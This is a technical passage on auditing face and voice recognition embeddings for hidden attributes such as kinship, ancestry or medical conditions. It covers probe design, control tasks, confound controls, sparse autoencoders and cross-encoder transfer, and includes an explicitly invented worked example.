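The probe has to combine the two embeddings before it sums anything. One option is to multiply them coordinate by coordinate and learn a weight for each product, which amounts to a cosine similarity with 512 adjustable weights. Another is a bilinear probe, aᵀWa′, which learns a weight for every pair of coordinates, one from each embedding. For 512-number embeddings, that is 262,144 weights, far more than a dataset of a hundred families can determine.

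The number of pairs can also make a dataset look larger than it is. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, but one family with unusually distinctive voices affects many of those pairs, so a bootstrap for kinship should resample whole families.

The choice of unrelated pairs also matters because, as Mishra and Kinnunen point out, an overall error rate depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated mixed-gender pairs and 35% of unrelated same-gender pairs. Its false-alarm rate is 20% if half the unrelated pairs are mixed-gender, but 8% if nine in ten are. Error rates from two kinship studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use a similar mix of pairs.

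### What each kind of test can show

| Test | What the researcher trains | What a good score on new people shows, once confounds are excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot threshold | Nothing except the threshold | The encoder's own distances reflect the attribute |
| Linear probe | One weight per coordinate | The attribute varies along some direction in the embedding |
| Nonlinear probe | A small network | Someone with enough labels can extract the attribute from the embedding |
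| Fine-tuning | The encoder itself | The input contains the attribute and the network can learn it |

A linear probe can detect an attribute that a similarity threshold misses. *Perceptual Reality Transformer* (2025) gives the example of an embedding z = (u, εa), in which an attribute a occupies one small coordinate and other content u fills the rest. If u has length 1, a is +1 or −1, and ε is 0.1, then whether two inputs share the attribute changes their cosine similarity by only about 0.02, and ordinary differences in u would change it much more. A linear probe can still recover the attribute perfectly by putting all its weight on the last coordinate.

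A nonlinear probe can find patterns that no single direction captures. For example, if people have a condition exactly when two coordinates of their embeddings have the same sign, a linear probe does no better than chance, but a small network can learn the rule.

A fine-tuned encoder's performance is poor evidence of what the original embeddings contain, but it is a useful upper bound on a probe's score. Belinkov recommends reporting such a bound, such as the score of a dedicated model trained on the raw inputs. A probe with an AUC of 0.70 has recovered nearly all the information about the attribute in the image if the dedicated model reaches 0.72, but if the dedicated model reaches 0.99, either the encoder has discarded much of that information or the probe has missed it.

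A high score also does not mean that the attribute shapes much of the embedding. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), a probe on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The paper warns against reading these figures as the relative contributions of speaker and sound information. It proposes an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction by reconstructing the representation from the features suspected of contributing to it.

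### Does the embedding hold the attribute, or did the probe learn it?

A linear probe gives an embedding x the score w·x + b, where w contains 512 weights and b is a constant, so it has 513 adjustable numbers. Suppose a researcher takes 513 people and labels each of them +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. To fit these labels exactly, the probe must satisfy

w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, 513

This is a system of 513 linear equations in 513 unknowns. It has a solution for every possible labelling if the points are in general position, meaning that no 511-dimensional flat surface contains them all. Every labelling of any subset of the points then has a solution too. In two dimensions, for example, a straight line can separate three points in all eight possible ways unless they lie on one line.

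Perfect training accuracy on 513 people is therefore no evidence that the embedding encodes the attribute. Larger training sets help only gradually. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that a linear probe can still fit half of all possible labellings of 1,026 points. In one of Hai and Li's experiments, the training AUC stayed near 1 at every sample size tested, although the AUC on new sentences was only about 0.7.

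Memorising coin-toss labels doesn't help a probe with new people, so a separate test set solves this problem. The dispute about probes concerns test inputs that are new but similar enough to the training inputs for memorisation to help. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for example, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors that the language model ELMo assigns to each word in a sentence. The test sentences were new, but most of their words had appeared in training, so a probe could recognise the word "table" from its vector and recall that it is usually a noun, even if the vector contained no information about grammar as such.

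"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" introduced a control task to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. Each distinct word gets a random part of speech, which stays the same in every sentence. A probe can solve the control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

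| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because the same network can memorise an arbitrary labelling almost as well. The linear probe is about as accurate and has much less capacity to memorise. Selectivity can also change how representations compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

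In a face dataset, the control task assigns a random label to each person instead of each word. If the test set contains new photographs of people from the training set, a probe can identify them and reproduce their labels. If no one appears in both sets, the random labels in the test set are impossible to predict, and the probe should score at chance on the control task. A higher score means that someone appears in both sets, perhaps under two names.

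A group-level version of the control task is more useful for detecting confounds. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes language models at successive positions in a chain of reasoning, where the position alone can help predict the answer. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among them. In an audit of medical photographs, the groups could be clinics instead of positions. Shuffling diagnoses within each clinic keeps the differences between clinics but breaks the link between a diagnosis and an individual face. If the probe scores 0.80 with the real labels and 0.76 with the shuffled ones, most of its performance comes from distinguishing the clinics.

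The control task rules out memorisation but not confounds, so a probe that detects the clinic's camera can be highly selective by the per-person measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

### Measuring how hard the probe had to work

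Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. If the embeddings make the labels easy to predict, the message can be short. One version, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without any help, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Sender and receiver then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

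L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block of labels | embeddings, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which take 1,000 bits to send without a probe. For one attribute, a probe trained on 100 labels reduces the remaining labels to half a bit each, for a total of 100 + 900 × 0.5 = 550 bits. For another attribute, the probe doesn't help until it has been trained on 400 labels and then performs equally well, for a total of 400 + 600 × 0.5 = 700 bits. Both probes end with the same performance, but the shorter code shows that the first attribute is easier to extract.

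Voita and Titov measured code length on the control task with random parts of speech. On ELMo's lowest layer, a large probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), which suggests that accuracy is an unreliable measure of what ELMo encodes. The code length was 302 kilobits for the random labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten.

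Description length measures how easily a probe can extract something that predicts the labels. A short code is not evidence against a confound, because a confound such as an obvious difference between cameras is also easy to learn and compresses the labels well.

### How strong a probe to use

The control-task results support using simple probes, but Belinkov's review describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. The choice depends on the purpose of the test. A privacy audit should use the strongest probe the data can support, because an attacker would. A researcher who wants to know how an encoder organises information learns more from a simple probe, or from the trade-off between complexity and accuracy.

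*Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticizes selectivity as a measure. The paper tested a method that extracts parts of speech by prompting a language model instead of training a separate classifier. The method's accuracy on the random labels was 74.48%, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the representation may make some arbitrary labellings easier to learn than others.

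### Comparison with an untrained encoder

A probe can beat guessing even when the encoder has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which a careless analysis of brain scans found responses to photographs of people in a dead fish. The paper proposes a test to prevent similar mistakes with neural networks. The researcher gives the same architecture new random weights B times, trains the same probe on each version, and calculates

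p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a widely used language model, with probes that judged whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 randomly initialised versions of the model. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the trained model's middle layers could be distinguished from the random versions. Much of the information is already in the words and survives a pass through random weights, so the paper does not conclude that the other layers lack it.

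An auditor concerned about privacy needs to know whether anyone can extract the attribute, and it hardly matters whether training put it there. To support a claim that identity training produced the capability, the auditor should report how far the trained encoder exceeds untrained encoders with random weights, and also compare it with the network from which identity training started, if there was one.

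### Controls against confounds

Two probes can be equally accurate while responding to different things. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows this with a simple calculation. Suppose one probe gives patients a score of 1 and everyone else 0. A second probe gives the same scores but adds 0.5 for any photograph taken with the clinic's camera. Patients then score 1 or 1.5 and everyone else scores 0 or 0.5, so every patient still ranks above every unaffected person, and both probes have an AUC of 1.

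Klein trained probes on a language model to distinguish biographies of surgeons from those of nurses, using training data in which 90% of the surgeons were men and 90% of the nurses were women. Klein then had another model change only the names, pronouns and gendered nouns in the test biographies. Among 65 probes with statistically equivalent AUCs, these edits moved the score by 9% to 42% of the average gap between surgeons' and nurses' scores. When the training data had no correlation between gender and occupation, the net shift was at most 8%.

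Choosing the probe by its performance on cases that break the correlation also helped. When Klein selected the probe that best separated female surgeons from male nurses, the average shift fell from 22% to 13%, and the AUC dropped by only 0.001. A medical audit could similarly choose the probe that best separates patients photographed outside the clinic from unaffected people photographed inside it.

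If the data records a suspected confound, a researcher can train a classifier on that confound alone. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends building the strongest possible classifier from surface differences between the groups, in addition to running a task with random labels. For kinship, the classifier that detected faces from the same photograph served as this baseline. If a classifier given only age, sex and camera model scores as well as the probe, the probe's score is not evidence that it uses any other information. If the classifier scores lower, the probe may still rely on those attributes and gain only a little from other information.

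Matching removes a recorded confound from the comparison. The researcher pairs each patient with an unaffected person of the same age and sex, photographed with the same camera, and then checks that the confound-only classifier performs at chance. Matching works best when it covers the training data as well as the test data. Hai and Li trained gender probes on data where gender correlated with sentence topic. On balanced test data, the probes' AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615, although individual results varied a lot. A confound in the training data can therefore hide a real signal, because the probe learns the easier cue and fails when that cue disappears.

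Another option is to construct cases in which the confound carries no information. *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (2026) studied encoders for three-dimensional CT scans, where a probe might measure organ size instead of the intended attribute. On attributes designed to be independent of size, the score from size stayed near its theoretical minimum. The paper's conclusions for size, density, texture and disease were the same across thirteen probe designs.

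Near-duplicates need separate treatment because they can end up in both the training and test sets even after a careful split. One patient may have two record numbers, or two datasets may contain copies of the same picture. Searching for pairs with very high cosine similarity finds most of them, but someone has to check that the pairs are not twins. Duplicates also invalidate the statistics. When Hai and Li repeated examples in pure noise, even their cautious test gave a false positive 12% of the time instead of 5%.

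None of these methods covers a confound that nobody has thought of. The best protection is to apply the probe, without refitting it, to data that other people collected elsewhere with different equipment. An unknown quirk of the original dataset is unlikely to recur there, though hospitals that follow the same protocol may share some quirks.

### An invented example

Suppose an auditor tests whether a face recognition encoder reveals sleep apnoea. The patients' photographs come from a sleep clinic, and the unaffected people's come from staff identity cards. A linear probe reaches an AUC of 0.80 on people who were supposedly not in the probe's training data. The figures in this example are invented.

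| Stage | Probe's AUC | AUC from age, sex, weight and camera alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Patients matched with unaffected people | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Matched people at a second hospital | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The auditor first finds that one test patient in eight also appears in the training set under a second record number. If the probe ranks all these patients above every unaffected person and has an AUC of 0.77 for the rest, its overall AUC is 0.125 × 1 + 0.875 × 0.77, or about 0.80. Removing the duplicates lowers the AUC to 0.77.

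The confound-only classifier scores 0.72, because the patients are older and heavier than the staff, and the clinic uses a different camera. The auditor matches the two groups on all four variables and refits the probe, which now scores 0.66. The same probe scores 0.62 (95% interval roughly 0.58 to 0.66) on 400 patients and 400 matched unaffected people at the second hospital. Probes on untrained versions of the encoder average 0.54 there, so training seems to have made the condition somewhat easier to detect.

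The auditor still has evidence of a signal, but the signal is much weaker than it appeared at 0.80. The size of each drop depends partly on the order in which the auditor adds the controls, so the auditor cannot attribute a drop of exactly 0.11 to the camera and the other matched variables.

Matching on weight is also debatable, because excess weight can cause sleep apnoea and is visible in the face. To test whether the encoder detects something specific to the condition, the auditor should match on weight. However, an insurer could use weight to guess who has sleep apnoea, so a privacy audit should match on the camera but not on weight.

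The fall from 0.66 to 0.62 could mean the first hospital's data contained another confound, or that different equipment shifted the embeddings and made the probe's weights less suitable. Refitting the probe on separate patients from the second hospital would help distinguish these explanations. If the score recovered to 0.66, a shift in the embeddings would be the more likely explanation, provided the second hospital's data had no confound of its own.

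### When the probe finds nothing

An attribute may be present even if a probe for it scores 0.5, because the pattern may be too complex for the probe to detect, as in the example where a condition depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign. Terhörst and colleagues tried many network designs for their probe and found that accuracy for each attribute mostly varied by only 1% to 2%. A slightly unsuitable network is therefore unlikely to explain why their probe failed on some attributes, though all the designs were of the same general type.

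There may also be too few examples. After cleaning their labels, Terhörst and colleagues had nine positive examples of "round face" for training, and three positive and 250 negative examples for testing. By the formula for σ₀, a useless probe could easily score between 0.17 and 0.83 on such a test. Terhörst and colleagues marked this and 14 other attributes as having too few examples for a meaningful analysis.

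Some attributes are detectable in only a fraction of the people who have them. If only 30% of patients with a condition show signs of it in the face, a perfect probe ranks those patients above all unaffected people and does no better than chance on the other 70%. Its AUC is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Hai and Li found a similar effect in language models. Their probes had an AUC of 1.0 when every sentence mentioned a demographic group, but 0.67 to 0.73 when only 30% did.

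A sample-size calculation shows which signals a test could have detected. For equal numbers of people with and without the attribute, σ₀ is close to 1/√(3n), where n is the total number in the test set. To have an 80% chance of detecting a given AUC at the 5% level, the test needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² / [3 (AUC − 0.5)²] ≈ 2.06 / (AUC − 0.5)²

| AUC to detect | People needed in the test set |
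|---|---|
| 0.70 | 52 |
| 0.60 | 206 |
| 0.55 | 824 |
| 0.52 | 5,150 |

Hai and Li multiply σ₀ by 1.4 to allow for cross-validation, which roughly doubles these numbers. For a rare attribute, the number of people who have it matters most. With 20 patients and 2,000 unaffected people, the smallest AUC the test could reliably detect is about 0.66. If the same total were split equally between the two groups, it would be about 0.53. If the test was too small to detect the signal that matters, the result should be reported, in Hai and Li's words, as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased."

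The calculation covers chance variation in the test set but assumes that the probe has already learned the pattern. To check that assumption, the auditor runs a positive control, which repeats the procedure on an attribute the embedding is known to contain, with the same number of training examples. For ArcFace, that attribute could be glasses, which probes predict well from its embeddings. If the probe cannot detect glasses with 50 wearers and 50 non-wearers, its failure to detect sleep apnoea with 50 patients is very weak evidence that the embedding lacks that information.

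Glasses are conspicuous, however, so a probe might find them but miss a subtle medical sign. The auditor can make a harder control by adding a small fixed vector to the embeddings of randomly chosen people and training the probe to identify those people. Repeating this with smaller vectors shows the weakest signal the procedure can detect. This works only for signals that lie along one direction, so a nonlinear probe would need a more complex planted pattern.

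Suppose the probe passes these checks and scores an AUC of 0.51 on 824 people, half of them patients, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.55. The auditor can then say that this probe's AUC on people like these is probably no higher than 0.55. To check whether more training data would raise the score, the auditor can refit the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the training set. If the test score is still rising with the full set, a larger study might find the attribute.

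## How to search for attributes nobody has named

A probe needs labelled examples, so it can test only for attributes that someone already suspects. To find others, an auditor has to look for groups or directions in the embeddings and then work out what each one means.

### Clustering

K-means is the simplest way to look for groups. The auditor chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm picks k starting centres at random. It assigns each embedding to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance

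Σ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖²

where c(i) is the centre of the group that contains embedding eᵢ. The algorithm receives no labels.

*Metric Embedding Sub-discrimination Study* (Furlong, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) applied k-means to a face encoder from the Dlib software library. The encoder outputs 128 numbers per face, and its developer trained it on identity alone, using about 3 million pictures of 7,485 people. The researchers sorted pictures by hand into small test sets, half with an attribute and half without, then checked whether grouping the pictures into two clusters with k-means reproduced their sorting.

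| Attribute | Pictures in each test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone (dark or pale) | 100, of different people | 99.3% |
| Gender | 100, of different people | 99.3% |
| Age (young or old) | 100, of different people | 94.1% |
| Thick-framed glasses | 10, of one person | 97.2% |
| Beard | 10, of one person | 95.8% |
| Thin-framed glasses | 10, of one person | 75.3% |

Accuracy at separating two facial expressions varied widely, from 41% to 100%, and the 100% came from a set of four pictures.

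Clustering would find much less in an ordinary collection, because sorting the pictures by hand made the attributes easier to separate. Dividing a set with both skin tones into two clusters always split it by skin tone, so Furlong and colleagues could test gender and age only in sets with a single skin tone. In a balanced set of 200 pictures, four clusters also separated men from women, and eight separated young from old too. An auditor with unsorted pictures would not know how many clusters to use. The researchers first tried Chinese whispers, an algorithm that sets the number of clusters automatically, but it performed poorly.

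The equal split matters too. Suppose an attribute shifts the embedding by a distance δ, and a share p of n pictures have it. Splitting the pictures by that attribute reduces the total squared distance by

n · p(1 − p) · δ²

The reduction is 0.25nδ² when p is 50%, but only about 0.01nδ² when p is 1%. A condition that affects one person in a hundred must therefore shift the embedding about five times as far as one that affects half of people to produce the same reduction, so k-means will normally split the data by something more common.

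The groups may not be natural either, since k-means divides any set of points into k groups. Leroy and colleagues found that none of 40 attributes formed distinct clusters in the five encoders they tested, although many attributes affected the distances between people. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that two clusters of face embeddings matched gender, but that finer clusters matched no single attribute. For instance, two of the finer clusters mixed faces that looked Indian with faces that looked white. *Discovering Intersectional Bias via Directional Alignment in Face Recognition Embeddings* (Serna, 2025) argues that shared attributes form directions in the embedding space, so methods that group neighbouring embeddings miss some combinations of attributes.

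### Changing one thing in the picture

Another approach is to alter a picture in a known way and measure how its embedding moves. This needs no labelled photographs, but attributes such as head rotation and hair colour are hard to compare because changes in them have no common unit.

Leroy and colleagues avoid the problem by ignoring how far the embedding moves and recording only the direction. For a picture with embedding e, let v(e) be a vector of length 1 that points the way the embedding moves when the attribute changes slightly. They compare these vectors for nearby pictures e and e′ of the same person:

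energy = average of [1 − v(e) · v(e′)]

If the attribute always pushes the embedding the same way, the energy is 0. If the directions are unrelated, it is about 1. An encoder trained to ignore an attribute should reduce its effect to small, disordered movements, which would give it high energy. In a test of this idea on a small network that classified points described by six numbers, only two of which were useful, the four useless numbers had clearly higher energy.

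For real encoders, they used the image generator GAN-Control to make more than 120,000 pictures of 40 synthetic people. The generator varied head angle, age, hair colour, lighting or expression, and simple image edits changed brightness, hue and quality. FaceNet had lower energy than ArcFace and AdaFace for every attribute, which means it is more sensitive to all of them. Age and head angle were among the attributes that most affected all three encoders.

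If the energy is low, the embedding responds consistently, so a probe may detect the attribute even if the embedding moves only slightly. But the method covers only changes that someone can think of and produce. Generators also tend to change several things at once, for example by greying the hair of a face they make older.

### Finding directions and decoding them

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without a list of attributes. It picks the direction along which the embeddings vary most, then repeatedly picks the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. For embeddings of ordinary face photographs, these directions tend to mix many features, because the parts of a face vary together.

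Plesh, Križaj and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Interpretable Feature Directions in the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, isolated one part of the face at a time. For example, they cut the nose from each of 163 portraits and blended it into each of the others, producing about 26,000 composites. For each surrounding face, they averaged the embeddings of its composites and subtracted that average from each one. This left mainly the effect of the nose, and they applied PCA to the results.

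The researchers moved a face's embedding along a direction v, from t to t + αv, to see what v meant. They then passed the result to a decoder, a network trained to turn embeddings back into pictures. In all three encoders tested, the first three nose directions appeared to change the nose's length, the prominence of its bridge and its width. The first three directions for the eye region corresponded to shadowed eyes, eyebrow thickness and iris colour. The strongest direction for the lower face was facial hair, which worried the researchers because men often change it. This result fits the earlier finding that encoders keep information about hair.

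Plesh and colleagues assigned these meanings by looking at the decoded faces, so the meanings are partly a matter of judgement. The decoder also fills in any details the embedding leaves open with whatever was typical in its training data. If people with long noses often had heavy eyebrows in that data, the decoder might draw heavier eyebrows as it lengthens the nose. The composites allow a partial check, since only the nose differed between them. A change elsewhere in the decoded face means that either the encoder mixes the features together or the decoder added something. An auditor can also skip the decoder and look at the real photographs whose embeddings lie furthest along the direction.

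### Learning a dictionary of concepts

PCA can return at most as many directions as the embedding has numbers, but an encoder may represent more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) summarises, networks can do this because only a few features are active for any one input. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover them. It is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and describes each embedding x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

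x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the usual training objective, which is to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises large or numerous weights. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the embedding is (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on the first two directions, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or with a weight of 1 on the third, for a penalty of λ. Training favours using the third direction alone, which is more likely to match one concept.

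*Position* (2025) argues that the strength of sparse autoencoders is discovering unknown concepts. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* applies them to text embeddings for search engines, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies them to embeddings of the land surface. An early example for faces is *Investigating the Interpretability of Biometric Face Templates Using Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which interprets each direction by finding the images that activate it most. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) turned this kind of analysis into a software library, but a person still had to name most of the features by looking at pictures.

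### SCOUT

*SCOUT* (2026), by Leon Todorov, Peter Rot and colleagues, automates the naming. They trained one sparse autoencoder for each of four face encoders, using about 17 million embeddings per encoder. Each autoencoder's dictionary has 8,192 directions for embeddings of 512 numbers, and a face activates 32 of these directions on average. Training keeps the strongest weights in each batch and sets the rest to zero, instead of using the penalty above.

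The user then types descriptions of a concept and its opposite, such as "bald person" and "thick hair". CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, picks the 1,024 training pictures that fit best and the 1,024 that fit worst. For each direction, the selectivity is

S = (share of best-fitting pictures that activate it) − (share of worst-fitting pictures that activate it)

For each of the ten most selective directions, the researchers collect the 10,000 pictures that activate it most, with no person appearing twice. They keep a direction if CLIP classifies at least 80% of its pictures as showing the concept. For baldness, the share was between 92.3% and 100% in the four encoders.

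The table gives one concept per encoder that is not on standard lists of face attributes. The last two columns show how often the encoder fails to match two pictures of the same person, before any edit and after the most harmful edit along a single direction.

| Encoder | Training loss | Concept found | Agreement | Misses, unedited | Misses, worst edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iResNet-50 | AdaFace | Forehead dot | 82.5% | 0.33% | 0.67% |
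| iResNet-100 | ArcFace | Animated faces | 80.7% | 0.27% | 0.63% |
| ViT-Base | AdaFace | Singing | 89.9% | 0.23% | 0.73% |
| Swin-Tiny | CosFace | Long red hair | 84.1% | 0.20% | 0.67% |

These matches are unlikely to be due to chance. Even for a direction that half of all pictures activate, selectivity would vary by only about 0.02 by chance, so the best of 8,192 meaningless directions should stay below 0.1. The four concepts in the table scored between 0.50 and 0.77. The names are less certain, because the "singing" direction might respond to microphones or open mouths, and CLIP would probably still match most of the same pictures to "singing". Singing doesn't help identify most people, but professional singers are often photographed singing, so the encoder may retain information about it for the same reason it seems to retain information about hats.

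To edit an embedding, Todorov and colleagues add α times the chosen direction and rescale the result to length 1. They tested every direction at α = 1, which turns the embedding by about 45° if the embedding and the direction are at right angles. The rate of missed matches rose by at most 0.50 percentage points, and they conclude that the edits barely affect identity matching. But their threshold was very permissive, accepting 1% of comparisons between different people. A 45° turn lowers a typical same-person score by about 30%, which could cause many more misses at the strict thresholds that most recognition systems use.

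They also decoded the edited embeddings with two independently trained decoders, which reduces the risk of mistaking something a decoder added for a property of the embedding. For all four concepts tested, the change was in the same direction with both decoders but differed in size. For one face edited towards smiling, CLIP's smile score rose by 0.32 with one decoder and by 0.94 with the other.

Ancestry was harder to control than baldness. Edits towards "bald" raised the CLIP score by up to 0.92, and the edited embedding kept a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the original. For "East Asian", the score rose by at most 0.53 and the similarity fell to 0.76. Perhaps the encoders spread ancestry over many directions because it affects the whole face.

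SCOUT still requires someone to think of a concept and type it in. An auditor looking for unknown attributes would instead have to go through the dictionary and look at the pictures that activate each direction. At a minute per direction, 8,192 directions would take about 137 hours. Some attributes would still be missing, because the reconstructed embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.77 to 0.83 with the originals, which leaves between 31% and 41% of an embedding's squared length outside the reconstruction. The larger FaceMINT dictionaries reconstruct embeddings almost perfectly but contain 65,536 directions.

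Rare conditions are at a disadvantage here too. An average direction in SCOUT is active for one face in 256. A syndrome that affects one person in 10,000 is about 40 times rarer, so giving it its own direction would reduce the reconstruction error only slightly.

### Grouping the false matches

An auditor can examine the encoder's mistakes instead of analysing all embeddings. If two different people have very similar embeddings, they presumably share something that the encoder responds to.

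The auditor compares everyone in a collection with everyone else and keeps the pairs of different people that score above a strict threshold. Some will be one person filed under two names, so those have to come out first. For the rest, the auditor checks what the two people have in common in the available records, such as birthplace, surname, clinic or camera, and compares this with random pairs:

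enrichment = (share of false matches that have the property in common) / (share of random pairs that do)

An enrichment well above 1 points to an attribute worth testing with a probe.

Inspecting false matches could have revealed that face and voice encoders respond to kinship, even if nobody had recorded who was related to whom. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 people, who form about 50 million pairs, including 1,000 pairs of siblings. At a strict threshold, the encoder wrongly matches one in a million pairs of strangers and 1% of sibling pairs, producing 50 false matches between strangers and 10 between siblings. If 80% of sibling pairs share a surname but only one in 1,000 pairs of strangers does, about 8 of the 60 false matches will share a surname, compared with an expected 0.06 in 60 random pairs. The auditor would quickly notice the difference, though a shared surname can also reflect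 shared ancestry.

The threshold has to be strict. A looser one that accepted 1% of strangers and 20% of siblings would produce roughly 500,000 false matches, only 200 of them sibling pairs, and the surnames would hardly stand out.

The photographs from the twins festival come close to a real demonstration of such a search. Identical twins made up 94% of FaceNet's high-scoring comparisons there. If the researchers compared each twin once with his or her sibling, twins account for only about 1,400 of the 5.1 million comparisons, so they were overrepresented more than 3,000-fold among the high scores. Anyone reading the high-scoring pairs alongside names and birth dates would have seen that most were twins. Most collections contain far fewer twins, so the same search would find fewer of them.

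If there are no useful records, the auditor can use a sparse autoencoder to roughly divide each pair's cosine similarity among dictionary directions, then cluster the pairs by the directions that contribute most. Serna's method, LatentAlign, also groups faces along directions in the embedding space without attribute labels. The auditor still has to name the groups. Different families share different features, so kinship might not form a single group, whereas a shared surname would show up across all the families.

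Unexpectedly low similarity scores can also be informative. If two pictures of the same person score low, something about the person or the picture has changed, such as age, weight or the camera.

Error grouping is poor at finding rare diseases. Among 100,000 people, a condition that affects one in 10,000 has about 10 patients, who form 45 of the 5 billion possible pairs. At a false match rate of one in a million, strangers produce about 5,000 false matches. Even if two patients were 1,000 times as likely to match as two strangers, the expected number of matches between patients would be 0.045.

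### Whether findings carry over to another encoder

An auditor who finds an attribute in one encoder will want to know whether others contain it. Comparing their embeddings directly doesn't work, because each encoder arranges its coordinates in its own way. But two encoders may still describe faces similarly, in which case a single matrix M can convert one kind of embedding into the other:

e_B ≈ M e_A

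A researcher estimates M from pictures that have passed through both encoders.

In *Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021), McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues did this for ten face encoders that differed in architecture, training data or loss. At a threshold that accepted 1% of different-person pairs, the encoders accepted an average of 96% of same-person pairs when both embeddings came from the same encoder. The average was 95% when the two embeddings came from different encoders and M mapped one to the other, and 91% when M could only rotate the embeddings.

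*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (Rubab, Tong and Ross, 2026) extended the test to general-purpose image models. Without a conversion, searching one model's embeddings with another's found the right person about 2% of the time. After a linear conversion, the rate was 97% between face encoders and 71% between general-purpose models. The conversions were learned from different people than those in the test. When a conversion learned on one photo collection was applied to another, the general-purpose models averaged 39%, while the face encoders still reached 95%. These results count against earlier research suggesting that separately trained networks produce incompatible embeddings, which would let an operator replace stolen embeddings by switching to a new network.

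If a linear probe with weights w detects an attribute in encoder B, the conversion also gives a probe for encoder A, because

w · (M e_A) = (Mᵀw) · e_A

The weights for A are therefore Mᵀw, and the auditor needs no new labels. Findings about clusters and false matches carry over less reliably because they depend on distances, which a rotation preserves but other linear conversions can change.

Both experiments measured only identity matching. M is fitted to reproduce the embedding as a whole, so it can be accurate overall and still lose an attribute that accounts for very little of the variation. Direct evidence on attributes is more limited, but it also suggests that encoders are similar. Plesh and colleagues found similar nose and eye directions in three encoders, SCOUT found a direction for baldness in four, and Leroy and colleagues report that ArcFace and FaceNet rank attributes similarly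 by their effect on distances. But in Plesh and colleagues' experiments, the two encoders trained without an angular margin arranged lighting angles along two roughly parallel paths, while the ArcFace encoder arranged them in a circle.

An attribute found in one face encoder is worth testing for in others. Failing to find it in one encoder is weaker evidence about the others, since a different loss or training set may preserve it in a form that is easier to detect.

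## What an audit can establish, and whether an attribute can be removed

An operator who wants to know what a face or voice encoder reveals can combine the tests and searches from the last two sections into one audit. It makes sense to start with the methods that take the least effort, because anyone who can run comparisons can exploit an attribute that the encoder's ordinary similarity scores reveal, while far fewer people could exploit one that appears only after fine-tuning.

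### The steps of an audit

1. List the attributes the encoder may plausibly retain. Permanent traits that help to tell people apart are the best candidates, followed by habits that rarely change between photographs, such as a hairstyle. Traces of the recording, such as the camera, belong on the list too.
2. Search for attributes missing from the list, for instance by checking what false matches have in common.
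3. Test each attribute zero-shot, using a threshold on the encoder's own similarity score.
4. Train probes on the frozen embeddings, with controls for memorisation and confounds.
5. Fine-tune the encoder on a modest amount of labelled data.
6. Record what each result required: how many labelled examples, how much training, and whether the tester needed the scores, the vectors or the encoder itself.

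The training data is a poor guide to which attributes an auditor can skip testing for. Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers revealed race even after training on faces of a single race.

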